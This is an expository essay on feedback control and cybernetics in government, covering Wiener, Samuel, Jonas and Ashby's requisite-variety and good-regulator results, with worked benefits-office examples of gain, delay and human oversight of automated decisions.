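# Feedback loops in government and the public's place in automated decisions

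## How a feedback loop works and where people can stand in it

Cybernetics is the study of communication and control by feedback in machines, organisms and organisations. Feedback is information about the results of an action, used to choose the next action. Thermostats use it, as do drivers keeping a car in its lane. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics in 1948, and later the management theorist Stafford Beer asked whether feedback could explain how societies govern themselves and help them govern better.

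The question came back when software began to make decisions about large numbers of people, such as who gets a loan or whose benefit claim is approved. Scholars proposed keeping a person "in the loop" to watch the software, and later proposed putting the public there. This loop is the control loop of engineering. It has definite parts and well-understood ways of failing, and both affect what a person or a whole public could do in it.

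### The parts of a loop

A household furnace is the usual example for teaching feedback loops. In Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook, it is 50°F outside and the thermostat is set to 55. At six in the morning, the setting rises to 65. The room is now colder than the setting, so the thermostat opens the gas valve, and the furnace heats the house faster than heat escapes through the walls. When the temperature climbs slightly past 65, the thermostat shuts the furnace off. The house then cools to slightly below the setting, and the cycle starts again.

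The goal is the thermostat's setting, 65 degrees. The thermometer is the sensor. The thermostat compares the reading with the goal, and engineers call the difference the error. The furnace supplies the correction, and the house is the controlled process. Cold weather and open doors are disturbances, which push the process away from the goal. Manzoor (2017), in *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance*, gives nearly the same list but separates the unit that decides on a correction from the one that carries it out. The distinction hardly matters in a house, but it does in an office, where the manager who orders overtime is rarely the person who works it.

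An imaginary benefits office wants to hold its backlog at 500 open claims. At the end of each month, a clerk counts the open claims (sensor), and a manager subtracts 500 (comparison) and moves staff onto claims or away from them (correction). The controlled process is the stock of claims, with new ones arriving and old ones leaving. A factory closure that brings in several hundred applicants at once is a disturbance.

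The sensor deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. The Pearson chapter gives the example of a thermostat near a fireplace, which keeps the living room at 68 degrees while someone in the study shivers. The same chapter retells a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a reading below 300 degrees. His supervisor found him holding the thermometer under the cold tap while the batch overheated. Staff at the benefits office can similarly lower the count of open claims by refusing people quickly.

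In all these cases the loop is closed, meaning that the measured result helps determine the next action. An open loop lacks that return path. A boiler on a timer runs for two hours however warm or cold the house is, and an office that assigns staff by last year's calendar works in much the same way. The Pearson chapter illustrates the difference with a simplified car, in which each degree of throttle adds 10 mph and a 1% slope reduces the speed by 5 mph. If the driver fixes the throttle for 65 mph on the flat, the car slows to 60 mph on the slope. If a controller opens the throttle by ten degrees for every mph the car is below the target speed, the slope slows the car by only about a twentieth of a mph.

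The closed loop also has a small flaw. On level ground the car settles at a little over 64 mph, slightly below the set speed. The correction is proportional to the error, so some error has to remain to hold the throttle open. The chapter's remedy is to set the dial slightly high.

### Negative and positive feedback

FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a summary of a textbook chapter, defines feedback broadly as two systems each influencing the other. The definition covers both helpful and harmful influence. Negative feedback reduces the gap between the actual state and the goal; the standard example is a thermostat. Positive feedback enlarges a deviation, so a small difference grows. "Positive" and "negative" describe the direction of the effect, not whether it is good, and positive feedback is often disastrous.

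Donella Meadows, a systems analyst, lists some everyday positive loops in an essay on where to intervene in complex systems. People with flu infect others, who then infect more people. Eroded soil supports fewer plants, so there are fewer roots to hold the soil and more of it erodes. The benefits office could easily have a positive loop too. If a long backlog leads claimants to phone about their claims, and the staff who decide claims have to answer, the backlog grows and more claimants phone.

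Meadows counts democracy as a negative feedback loop, in which voters learn what their representatives do and respond by keeping or removing them. She says the loop works only if information flows freely in both directions and the loop is strong enough relative to whatever it is meant to correct. A thermostat, for example, can keep a house warm on a cold day, but not if every window is open.

### Gain, delay and a correction that does harm

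Gain is how strong a correction is for an error of a given size. The car's controller had a high gain, which is why the slope barely slowed it, but too much gain can make a system unstable. If a public-address amplifier is turned up too far, sound from the speakers re-enters the microphone, comes out louder, and the system squeals. George Airy, Britain's Astronomer Royal, encountered instability when he tried to use a governor, a device that regulates the speed of a machine, to turn his telescopes steadily against the rotation of the earth. In 1840 he reported that the machine had become "perfectly wild".

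Delay, or lag, is the time between an event and the correction made in response to it. Meadows once stayed in an old London hotel where the shower took at least a minute to respond to the taps. The water swung from hot to cold and back to hot, because with a lag that long, anyone who keeps turning the tap until the water feels right will turn it too far.

The benefits office shows how gain and delay interact. Suppose it has 600 open claims against a target of 500, so the error is 100. Each month its manager overcorrects slightly, by 1.2 times the last measured error. If the count is up to date, the staff close 120 more claims than arrive in the first month, which leaves the backlog at 480 and the error at −20. The next month the manager eases off, 24 more claims arrive than the staff close, and the error is 4. The month after that, the error is −0.8, which is too small to notice.

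If the count reaches the manager one month late, and the error was also 100 the month before, the first correction is the same and the true error falls to −20. But the next month the manager still sees 100, so the staff clear another 120 claims and the error falls to −140. The manager then sees the −20 and eases off slightly, which brings the error to −116. The next month the manager sees the −140 and pulls many more staff away, which takes the error to 52. The backlog is now over target, but the latest report shows −116, so more staff leave and the error reaches 191. After five months of corrections, the excess has nearly doubled from the original 100 claims.

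| Month | Gain 1.2, current count | Gain 1.2, month-old count | Gain 1.0, month-old count | Gain 0.25, month-old count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | −20 | −20 | 0 | 75 |
| 2 | 4 | −140 | −100 | 50 |
| 3 | −0.8 | −116 | −100 | 31 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 52 | 0 | 19 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 191 | 100 | 11 |

A little algebra explains the columns. Write $e_n$ for the error in month $n$ and $g$ for the gain. With a current count,

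$$e_{n+1} = e_n - g e_n = (1-g)\,e_n,$$

so a gain of 1.2 multiplies the error by −0.2 every month and it soon vanishes. With a month-old count,

$$e_{n+1} = e_n - g e_{n-1}.$$

Trying a solution of the form $e_n = \lambda^n$ gives $\lambda^2 - \lambda + g = 0$. When the gain $g$ is above 1/4, the two roots are complex, so the error swings from one side of the target to the other. The product of the roots is $g$, so each has size $\sqrt{g}$. At a gain of 1.2 that is about 1.095, and the swings grow by nearly a tenth each month. At a gain of exactly 1 the swings repeat forever, whereas the same gain with a current count would remove the whole error in a single month.

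At 1/4 or below, the error can shrink to nothing without swinging. *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems* (Berezansky and Braverman, 2009) gives the general limit for readings $k$ months old as $k^k/(k+1)^{k+1}$, which is about 0.15 for two months and 0.11 for three. An office with older information can still reach its target smoothly, but only by making smaller corrections, and it takes correspondingly longer.

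Caution may not be enough to control a quantity that grows on its own, like the backlog fed by telephone calls. *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (2025) analyses a process that grows at a steady rate $\rho$ if nobody intervenes. Once the delay reaches a threshold, which is at most $1/\rho$, no correction proportional to the reading can stabilise the process. With growth of 10% a month, the threshold is at most ten months. Past that point the only options are fresher information, a different kind of correction, or slower growth. Meadows thinks slowing the growth is usually the easiest, since some delays, such as the time it takes to build something or for a child to grow up, can't be shortened.

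A real office would not match these figures exactly. Its backlog cannot fall below zero and its manager cannot call in unlimited staff, so the swings would be limited. But even there, nobody can judge whether a correction is good or bad without knowing how old the information behind it is.

### Four places for people

Suppose software now decides the claims in the benefits office. A human in the loop is a person who monitors an automated process like this one and can correct it. The idea comes from the field of supervisory control. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) quotes a definition by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, in which a computer runs a control loop by itself, acting on the world through its own machinery, while one or more operators are "intermittently programming and continually receiving information from" it. The operators' supervision forms a second loop around the computer's.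 An autopilot, for example, makes small adjustments all the time, while the pilot watches the instruments and occasionally enters a new course.

"In the loop" is still vague about the job, however, and people can hold at least four quite different places.

People can set the loop's goal. In the benefits office, they might choose a target of 500 open claims, or they might decide that the number of open claims is the wrong target and that the office should aim to pay people correctly within thirty days. The second decision changes the purpose of every other part of the loop. Meadows ranks a system's goals third among twelve places to intervene and adjustments to its numbers last. She admits that her list began as "not exactly tightly reasoned", so the ranking is an experienced analyst's judgement, not proof, but it fits the benefits office example.

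People can act as sensors. A claimant who complains about a late payment supplies a reading, and so does anyone who answers a survey. In one of Rahwan's examples, people who mark emails as spam help to train the filter. Someone else decides what counts as an error and what to do about it. A sensor also registers only what its designer built it to register. In *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) described surveys in which poor mothers said they most wanted "tot-lots", small playgrounds for young children. Most of them didn't know what else was available, Arnstein wrote, and might have answered differently had they known that free prepaid health insurance was a possibility.

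People can correct single outputs, which is what human review usually means. Rahwan imagines a credit-scoring system that rejects an adult because someone mistyped her age, and a reviewer who sees from her photograph that she is not a child. There is a long record of evidence on whether reviewers catch such errors in practice, but even a perfect reviewer fixes only one case. Unless someone reports the error to whoever maintains the system, it will reject the next applicant with the same problem. Rahwan also makes the human accountable when things go wrong, but a person can be blamed for a system without having the time or authority to change anything it does.

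A court, a minister or an electorate can also stop or replace the whole system. In Rahwan's account of ordinary government, citizens stay out of the details but judge the results and can replace the key people. This power is strong but imprecise, because a government cannot tell from a vote against it which of its many decisions the voter objected to. Meadows also argues that replacing the people in charge changes little if the system's structure, information and goals stay the same.

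One body can hold several of these places at once, and many people hold none. Manzoor lists being "the objects of control" as one way humans enter control systems. A claimant waiting for a decision is in the loop in that sense, as part of the controlled process.

### Informing the public and putting it in the loop

A government can tell people a lot about a system without giving them any of the four places in the loop. Arnstein ranked citizen participation on a ladder of eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top, and put informing on the third. Too often, she wrote, information flows one way, from officials to citizens, "with no channel provided for feedback and no power for negotiation". At a planning meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, black residents of an evenly mixed neighbourhood pointed out that the plan gave four playgrounds to the white district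 and two to theirs. An official answered with a long technical explanation of land costs, which most of them could not follow, and the meeting endorsed the plan.

Consultation, one rung up, does give the public a way to respond, but no assurance that the responses will count. The public becomes a sensor whose readings can be ignored. It is in the loop only if its responses can change what the system does next. A practical test is to ask whether the next decision would have been different if the public had replied differently.

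Publication alone can sometimes close a feedback loop. From 1986 the United States required factories to report their releases of hazardous air pollutants every year. The rule set no limits or fines for the emissions themselves, yet by 1990, according to Meadows, emissions had fallen by 40%. She credits corporate shame more than public anger. She does not compare the fall with what would have happened anyway, so the figure at most suggests that reporting caused it. If she is right, the loop closed because the companies cared what their neighbours thought of them. A company or an agency that did not care could have published the same numbers and carried on, and its neighbours could not have made it stop.

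Since the 1950s, governments, researchers and, lately, AI companies have tried many times to bring the public into a loop of this kind, and they tend to overstate the public's role when they describe these attempts. To assess each attempt, we need to know which of the four places the public actually held: setting the goal, supplying readings, correcting single decisions, or having the power to stop or replace the system.

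## Wiener on feedback in society, 1948 to 1964

Wiener came to questions of government through his work on anti-aircraft guns. A shell takes time to reach a plane, so the gunner has to aim ahead of it. If the shell is in the air for ten seconds and the bomber flies at 100 metres a second, the right point is a kilometre in front of the bomber, provided the pilot does nothing unexpected. During the Second World War, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a machine to find this point. Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that their predictor was meant to extrapolate the aircraft's future position from tracking data.

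In its simplest form, such a predictor takes a weighted sum of the places where the plane has been. Write $x(t)$ for the plane's position at time $t$ and $\tau$ for the shell's flight time. The forecast is

$$\hat{x}(t+\tau) = \int_0^\infty k(s)\,x(t-s)\,ds,$$

where $k(s)$ is the weight on the position $s$ seconds ago. The designer chooses the weights that make the average squared miss as small as possible. The best weights depend on how planes usually move, and nobody can work that out without a long record of flights under similar conditions. Wiener later met the same requirement when he thought about society, and there he doubted that anyone could satisfy it.

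Pickering traces a short 1943 essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, to this war work. In it Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth argued that an animal or a machine, such as a cat chasing a mouse or a homing torpedo, behaves purposefully when it uses negative feedback to close in on a goal. In *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener took the new field's name from the Greek word for steersman. He treated control and communication together, in both animals and machines, because a correction depends on a message about the last result.

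### A community and its messages

Wiener thought communication held a society together, and that a community extended only as far as information had some effect within it. Von Glasersfeld (1994), in *Wiener's Insight into Communication*, highlights his remark that what one individual knows is available to the race only if it changes how one individual behaves towards another. For example, if a farmer knows that the village well is bad but tells nobody, the villagers keep drinking from it.

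In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener suggested that the difficulty of transmitting language had for millennia limited the best size of a state to a few million people, and usually fewer, and that larger empires depended on better communications. He also thought messages had to travel in both directions. The first edition was partly a protest against organisations in which all orders come from above and none return, an ideal he attributed to "many Fascists, Strong Men in Business, and Government".

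Wiener thought that large societies had poorer homeostasis than small ones, despite having more means of communication. Homeostasis is a system's ability to keep its vital quantities within limits while its surroundings change. In a village, people know each other's business and can put pressure on a neighbour who cheats. A large society relies on newspapers, radio, films and schools to carry that sort of information. Wiener observed that the less profitable channels were disappearing, and that the others belonged to wealthy people and attracted people who wanted power. The people with the most to lose from a correction therefore controlled the messages that might prompt one.

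Wiener had no measurements to support the contrast with village life, and a village can also punish people just for being odd. But his point about ownership does not depend on villages treating people well.

### Why Wiener declined to go further

The anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson, who attended a series of conferences on feedback in New York with Wiener, urged him to devote much of his energy to social and economic problems. He reported their request in *Cybernetics* and turned it down. He agreed that the problems were urgent and hoped others would work on them, but he did not share Mead and Bateson's optimism about what that work could achieve.

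Wiener's main reason was that social statistics come in short runs. Figures on the steel industry from before the Bessemer process, which made steel cheap, are little help in understanding the industry afterwards. In *God and Golem, Inc* (1964), he guessed that the rules of the economic game undergo important revisions about every ten years. Ten years of monthly figures give 120 readings. Even if these were independent, which economic figures seldom are, their average would be uncertain by about 9% of the typical spread between them. Halving that uncertainty would take 480 readings. A radar set that reads a plane's position once a second collects that many in eight minutes, but an economist would need forty years of monthly figures, and the rules would have changed several times by then.

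Observers also disturb what they observe. Wiener pointed out that an investigation of the stock market is likely to upset it, and he doubted that any community his anthropologist friends had studied would ever be quite the same afterwards. In 1964 he also cited recent work by the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, which he took to show that commodity markets fluctuate partly because people are watching them.

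These objections are stronger against forecasting than against feedback. A thermostat does not need to predict the weather, because it responds once the room has cooled. A government might also respond to problems as it finds them, without a theory of what caused them. It would still have to know roughly how strong its corrections were and how long they took to work, since a strong correction based on an old reading can make the error bigger. Officials can learn those things only from the same short runs. The government would also have to detect the problems in the first place, which brings back the problem of who controls the messages.

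Wiener called the old comparison between the body politic and the human body useful, so long as people first tested ideas about feedback in engineering and biology, where conditions are steadier. In 1964 he explained that he had said less about social science than he might have because he expected his advice to cause "a flood of superficial and ill-considered work". He also worried that the new field was contributing to the concentration of power. In *Cybernetics* he mentioned people who hoped that a better understanding of society would outweigh this effect. Writing in 1947, he called that "a very slight hope".

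### Dubarle's machine for governing

Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar, made this worry concrete when he reviewed *Cybernetics* for *Le Monde* in December 1948. Wiener quoted the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing. It would collect information on matters such as production and markets, combine it with the average psychology of human beings, calculate how events were likely to develop and find the most favourable decision. He cited the anti-aircraft predictor as proof that a machine could work with probabilities. He thought government resembled a game in which the machine would make the state the best-informed player. Such a state could offer everyone else a choice between ruin and planned cooperation without needing violence.

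Dubarle did not expect the machine soon. In politics the rules change during play, partly because the players react to the results, and he mentioned the pollsters' failure in the 1948 American presidential election. He saw only two conditions under which the game would stabilize. Either most of the players would be ignorant enough for a skilled player to exploit them, or they would willingly leave their decisions to a few people with arbitrary privileges. In both cases the public becomes easier to predict because it no longer reacts to the results.

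Wiener feared that one person or a small group would use the machine to increase their control over everyone else. He considered the machine itself much too crude to take power on its own. He also thought that political leaders might do without the machine and adopt methods just as indifferent to human possibilities. A governing machine would work best on a population whose members differed little, which would give its owners a reason to discourage differences. Dubarle's public is the controlled process in the control loop. It also supplies readings, but it has no say in the goal and cannot stop the machine.

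Wiener also expected people to use such machines to avoid responsibility. In *God and Golem* he described "gadget worshipers", who admire machines partly because they can blame them for a terrible decision. He compared this to a firing squad in which some rifles hold blanks.

### Machines that learn

By 1960 Wiener had another worry, one that did not depend on anyone having bad intentions. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it, which people took to mean that they could always step in and change what it was doing. His chief evidence was a program that played checkers.

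Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written the program. At each turn it gives every legal move a score, based on features such as the number of pieces, their mobility and the squares they command. If the features are $f_1, \dots, f_n$, the score is

$$w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_n f_n,$$

and the program makes the move with the highest score. With fixed weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ it would be a rigid opponent, and a trick that beat it once would beat it every time. But now and then the program stops playing and goes through the record of past games, looking for the weights that best separate the games it won from the games it lost. In an illustration from *God and Golem*, the weights on command, mobility and number of pieces might come out as 10:3:2 instead of 9:4:4. The program then plays on with the new weights. After 10 to 20 hours of this it could beat Samuel.

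Samuel had chosen the features and written the rule for adjusting the weights, but he had not chosen the weights the program used to beat him. Wiener concluded that with this kind of programming, the designer no longer effectively understands many of the steps by which a machine reaches its results. He accepted that people might eventually work out any machine's behaviour, but by then the machine might have finished the job.

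### The argument from speed

Wiener treated human intervention as a feedback process, which needs information as well as the power to act. He compared the supervisor of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. The supervisor may likewise be able to switch the machine off but not know when to do so.

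His example from industry was a bottle factory that its owner has programmed for maximum productivity. The owner goes bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles he cannot sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The surplus is the rate of overproduction multiplied by the delay in noticing it. At 10,000 unsold bottles a day, a six-month delay leaves about 1.8 million bottles. A factory overproducing ten times as fast would accumulate the same surplus in eighteen days. The same supervision that was adequate for the slow factory is therefore inadequate for the fast one. Wiener's answer was that people's understanding of their machines should develop in step with the machines' performance.

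Speed matters less when someone can undo the action. A program that drafts a thousand wrong letters in a minute does little harm if a clerk reads them before they go out. Wiener allowed for this, since he was alarmed by action that was both "fast and irrevocable". He also noticed that a process can be too slow for one person to follow. Fifty years in science are like a day in one person's life, so a scientist sees too little of the process to judge whether it serves the ends he cares about. The same is true of anyone who tries to influence political history.

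### The argument from misstated goals

The bottle factory made as many bottles as possible, as its owner had asked, but he presumably wanted a profitable business. Wiener compared this kind of mistake to the one in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes on a talisman for £200 and receives the money from the factory where a machine has just killed his son.

Wiener's serious example was nuclear war. Nobody could train a machine on a series of real nuclear wars, so its programmers would have to use a war game. If the rules for winning the game left out national survival, the machine might win on points and destroy the country it was supposed to defend. Wiener wrote that when people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

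*God and Golem* explains why the problem is worse for a machine that works out of sight. People normally pursue a goal in stages and compare each stage with what they expected, so they can change their minds along the way. In Wiener's phrase, "the feedback goes through us". If nobody can inspect the machine until it has reached the final goal, its designers have to foresee everything at the start. Fail-safe devices help only with dangers that somebody has already recognised. For example, engineers can design a pump to fail by emptying itself because they already know that pumps can explode.

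Wiener therefore wanted people involved early. A translating machine could offer several versions of each sentence for an expert translator to choose from, instead of handing over a finished text for correction. He thought the case was at least as strong for medical diagnosis, where a machine might pick out useful signs but did not need to complete the diagnosis without the doctor. These proposals don't solve the problem of speed, because the expert needs enough time to decide, which slows the machine to a person's pace.

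### Samuel's refutation

Samuel rejected this account of his program. He published a refutation in *Science* in September 1960, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces its central passage. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie. It has no will, and apart from occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that has not gone in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He argued that anyone who thought otherwise had to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

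Samuel had the stronger argument about will. Wiener had compared machines to a clever Greek slave who ends up dominating a less intelligent Roman master, but nothing in a checkers program resembles the slave's wish to have his own way. Their disagreement about originality was partly about what the word meant. Wiener conceded in 1964 that the designer had, in one sense, built in all of the machine's intelligence. But he replied that if Samuel had foreseen all of the program's habits, he should have had no trouble defeating it, and for a time it beat him rather consistently. Samuel explained that he was no expert at checkers, and he began to win again after a little more instruction. Neither fact affects Wiener's point, which was only that an author can write every rule of a program and still fail to foresee what it will do.

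Samuel's refutation does not answer Wiener's argument about misstated goals. If a machine has only the intentions its programmer specified, it will pursue the wrong goal whenever the programmer specifies the wrong one. Samuel's description of an obedient machine is very close to Wiener's description of a literal-minded one.

Samuel's objection is no more effective against Wiener's argument about speed. Samuel agreed that machines could be dangerous in the same way as cars, which travel faster than their designers can run. Wiener's own example was a car that hits a wall before the driver can react, and that danger doesn't depend on the car having intentions.

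Samuel kept to his view. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) wrote of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". Computers had done a great deal of good by then. But Wiener's warning was conditional. It concerned fast, irreversible processes with badly chosen goals, and a good record in other uses is weak evidence that those are safe.

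Samuel also complained that people who followed Wiener were "flaying the computer for man's failings". Wiener might not have minded that description, since he agreed in an interview with U.S. News & World Report, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, that computers might one day get the upper hand, and he called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness".

### Whose purpose?

The philosopher Hans Jonas had made a more careful argument about machines and purposes in 1953, in an essay called *A Critique of Cybernetics*. He disputed the claim in the 1943 essay that feedback is enough for purposeful behaviour, and distinguished between having a purpose and serving one. A homing torpedo corrects its course towards a ship, but only the people who launched it want to sink the ship. An animal hunting for food also corrects its course, but it has a stake in the result because it will die if it doesn't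 eat. It has to keep going in order to exist, whereas a machine still exists when somebody switches it off. Feedback can explain how the torpedo and the animal reach their targets, but not why reaching them should matter to either.

A defender of the 1943 essay could reply that it used "purpose" only to describe a pattern of behaviour, which is all an engineer building a torpedo needs. That sense is not enough for a society, however. Suppose prices in some country return to the same level after every disturbance. An engineer might call that level the system's goal. But people with savings may be glad of it while people with debts would prefer inflation, and possibly nobody chose it. The behaviour of the prices cannot show who favours the level, whether anyone chose it, or whether it is a good one.

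Jonas had a related complaint about the idea that the exchange of information holds a society together. He found it empty because it left out what the information was about and why anybody should want it. This is a little unfair to Wiener, who cared a great deal about who owned the newspapers and how they used them. But Jonas was right that these concerns were Wiener's own and did not come from the theory of feedback.

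Unlike a torpedo, a society has members with needs and purposes of their own. Those purposes conflict, and a more accurate sensor won't reconcile them. Treating a society as a goal-seeking system requires somebody to say what the goal is, and the people who disagree need some way to contest it.

Wiener wrote in *God and Golem* that a goal-seeking mechanism will not necessarily seek our goals unless we design it to do so. He thought the goals would also need revision, and that the basis of any society's homeostasis had to be open to reconsideration sooner or later. He accused both East and West of trying to fix permanently the concepts of a long-past period, Marx's in the East and Adam Smith's in the West. He had protested against this rigidity in an article for *Voprosy Filosofii*, a Moscow philosophy journal, which printed it alongside a much longer article criticizing it from a strictly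 Marxist standpoint. Wiener had no doubt that an American journal would have treated it in much the same way.

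## Ashby's law of requisite variety and the good regulator theorem, 1956 to 1970

Wiener doubted that anyone could regulate a society well, but he had no way to measure the best a regulator could do. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out an upper limit. He stated it in terms of variety, which is the number of distinct states a system can take, or the logarithm of that number. A traffic light that can show red, red with amber, green or amber has a variety of four, or 2 bits using base-2 logarithms.

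### The table game

Ashby derived the limit from a game between two players, D for disturbance and R for regulator. D picks a row of a table, then R sees the choice and picks a column. The cell where they meet is the outcome, and R tries to get the outcome *a*.

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can win every time by answering row 1 with column β, row 2 with α and row 3 with γ. If R could not use column γ, D could win by picking row 3.

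The game would be too easy if, for example, column α had an *a* in every row, because R could play α without looking at D's move. Ashby therefore considered only tables in which no outcome appears twice in the same column. In such a table, if R always makes the same move, each of D's moves leads to a different outcome, so the outcomes have as much variety as D's moves.

Suppose D has twelve moves, the whole numbers from 1 to 12, and R has three, which are to subtract 0, 1 or 2 from D's number. Subtracting the same amount from twelve different numbers gives twelve different results, so the table meets Ashby's condition. To keep the results as uniform as possible, R can turn 1, 2 and 3 into 1, turn 4, 5 and 6 into 4, and so on. That leaves four possible results: 1, 4, 7 and 10.

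No strategy can do better, in this table or in any other of the same size that meets the condition. An outcome appears at most once in each column, so with three columns it appears at most three times in the whole table. It can therefore serve for at most three of the rows, and twelve rows need at least four outcomes. With $r$ rows and $c$ columns, the minimum is $r/c$. In logarithms, if $V_D$, $V_R$ and $V_O$ are the varieties of the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes,

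$$V_O \ge V_D - V_R.$$

Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, only a greater variety of responses can lower the minimum variety of outcomes for a given set of disturbances. With 12 disturbances and 3 responses, that minimum is $\log_2 12 - \log_2 3 = \log_2 4$, or 2 bits.

Ashby also proved a version for disturbances that are not equally common. It replaces the counts with entropy, written $H$, which is the average uncertainty in bits. Write $H(R|D)$ for the uncertainty about R's move that remains when we know D's, and $E$ for the outcome. The condition on the table becomes $H(E|R) \ge H(D|R)$, and then

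$$H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R) \le H(R) + H(E|R) \le H(R) + H(E),$$

which rearranges to

$$H(E) \ge H(D) - H(R) + H(R|D).$$

The last term, $H(R|D)$, is a penalty for R's ignorance. If R picks moves at random, $H(R|D)$ equals $H(R)$, so the two cancel and having many responses doesn't help R. *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014) sets out a later form of the law that also subtracts a term for buffering, which is passive protection, like the insulation in a house, that dampens disturbances without anyone having to choose a response.

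A regulator must also receive and send messages quickly enough. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His ten signallers each transmit 60 letters a minute, at 2 bits a letter, for eight hours a day. Together they transmit 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of the enemy's total variety of 10 million bits. Even with perfect intelligence, the general can dictate only 360,000 bits of orders in a twelve-hour day.

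### When the law applies

Ashby wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment". It is a fact about rectangular tables, much like the fact that four objects can form a square and three cannot. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, criticized the law for this, calling it a "limited tautology" and warning that people who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook ways of designing a controller. Ashby could have accepted the word "tautology". A theorem can still be useful, but someone has to check that its condition holds in each case, and often the condition doesn't hold.

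Another of Ashby's exercises has a butler who does not know which of three guests is coming to dinner. One drinks sherry or wine, another gin or brandy, and the third red wine, brandy or sherry. The butler has whisky, gin and sherry. Sherry suits two of the guests and gin suits the other, so two drinks are enough for three guests. The outcome "satisfied" appears twice in the sherry column. If an outcome can appear up to $k$ times in a column, the limit weakens to

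$$V_O \ge V_D - V_R - \log k.$$

Popular versions of the law tend to leave out what the controller has to regulate and how often it can act. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014), for example, states that a controller needs at least as much complexity as the system it controls. Yet a thermostat with only two responses, on and off, copes with cold weather, open doors and a room full of guests. It only has to respond to whether the room is too cold, and it can switch many times an hour.

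### What a standard form discards

A national government faces far more variety than its ministers can match. It can reduce the variety that reaches them by using categories, statistics and standard forms, or it can widen its range of responses by letting local officials decide. Beer later applied the law to organisations in much this way. Both methods have drawbacks, which a small example can show.

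Suppose every household that applies to the benefits office needs £100 a week, plus £40 if it has children, £30 if someone is disabled and £20 if it pays rent. That makes eight kinds of household, or 3 bits of variety, and we assume they are equally common. The application form has boxes for children and disability but none for rent. The office therefore has four rates, and sets each halfway between the needs of the two kinds of household it cannot tell apart.

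| Children | Disability | Need without rent | Need with rent | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | £100 | £120 | £110 |
| No | Yes | £130 | £150 | £140 |
| Yes | No | £140 | £160 | £150 |
| Yes | Yes | £170 | £190 | £180 |

Every household that pays rent ends up £10 short, and every other household gets £10 too much. The remaining variety is 1 bit, the minimum that Ashby's law allows when needs have 3 bits of variety and responses have 2. The form reduced the variety that reached the office, but not the variety among the households. The office's files don't show the problem, and neither do the averages, because the average need and the average payment are both £145.

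Averages are still good enough for some purposes. If food prices rise for everyone, the office can raise all four rates at once without knowing who pays rent. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) identifies a gap in Ashby's law, which does not distinguish large disturbances from small ones. A regulator that can respond on a large scale can use a coarse description of a large disturbance, but that description won't help it find the tenant who is £10 short.

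The office could instead let its staff add £20 for rent at their discretion. This works if staff can find out who pays rent. If they can't and decide by tossing a coin, and half the households pay rent, then a quarter of households end up £20 short, a quarter get £20 too much and half get the right amount. The variety of outcomes rises from 1 bit to 1.5 bits, so the discretion has made things worse.

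Officials must also be willing to use their discretion. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) separates what a system can do from what it will do, and only the second counts towards requisite variety. A clerk's power to waive a rule adds nothing to the office's variety if the clerk would never dare to use it.

A third option, called buffering, is to change the households' circumstances. If the government housed everyone for free, rent would no longer affect what a household needs, and the two boxes on the form would be enough. This may cost far more than adding a box.

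Delegation also changes who is in control. Ashby claimed that Hitler's control over Germany, as a regulator, "amounted to just 1 man-power, and no more". Subordinates can regulate more than one man can, but then they are making the choices. Ashby presented the claim as exact and left it to be tested in the future. The claim is easy to misread because the law limits how well a ruler can hold a country to a target, and a ruler needs very little variety to do enormous harm.

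### Every good regulator

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), Ashby and Roger Conant, an engineer at the University of Illinois, argued that building a model is a necessary part of regulation. If they were right, a government could not regulate an economy well without a model of it, although nobody need have built that model deliberately.

Conant and Ashby's proof concerns a system whose state $S$ varies at random with fixed probabilities. The regulator makes a response $R$, and $S$ and $R$ together determine the outcome $Z$. The regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each response in each state, so the proof assumes that the regulator has access to the state. The proof defines success as minimizing $H(Z)$, the entropy of the outcome.

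Suppose that in some state the regulator's response sometimes leads to one outcome and sometimes to another. If it always chose whichever of the two is already more common overall, the outcomes would become more predictable and their entropy would fall, so the original rule was not the best one. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives an example with three equally likely states. In two of them the regulator always gets outcome $z_1$, but in the third it tosses a coin between $z_1$ and $z_3$. The entropy is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always chooses $z_1$ instead, the entropy is zero.

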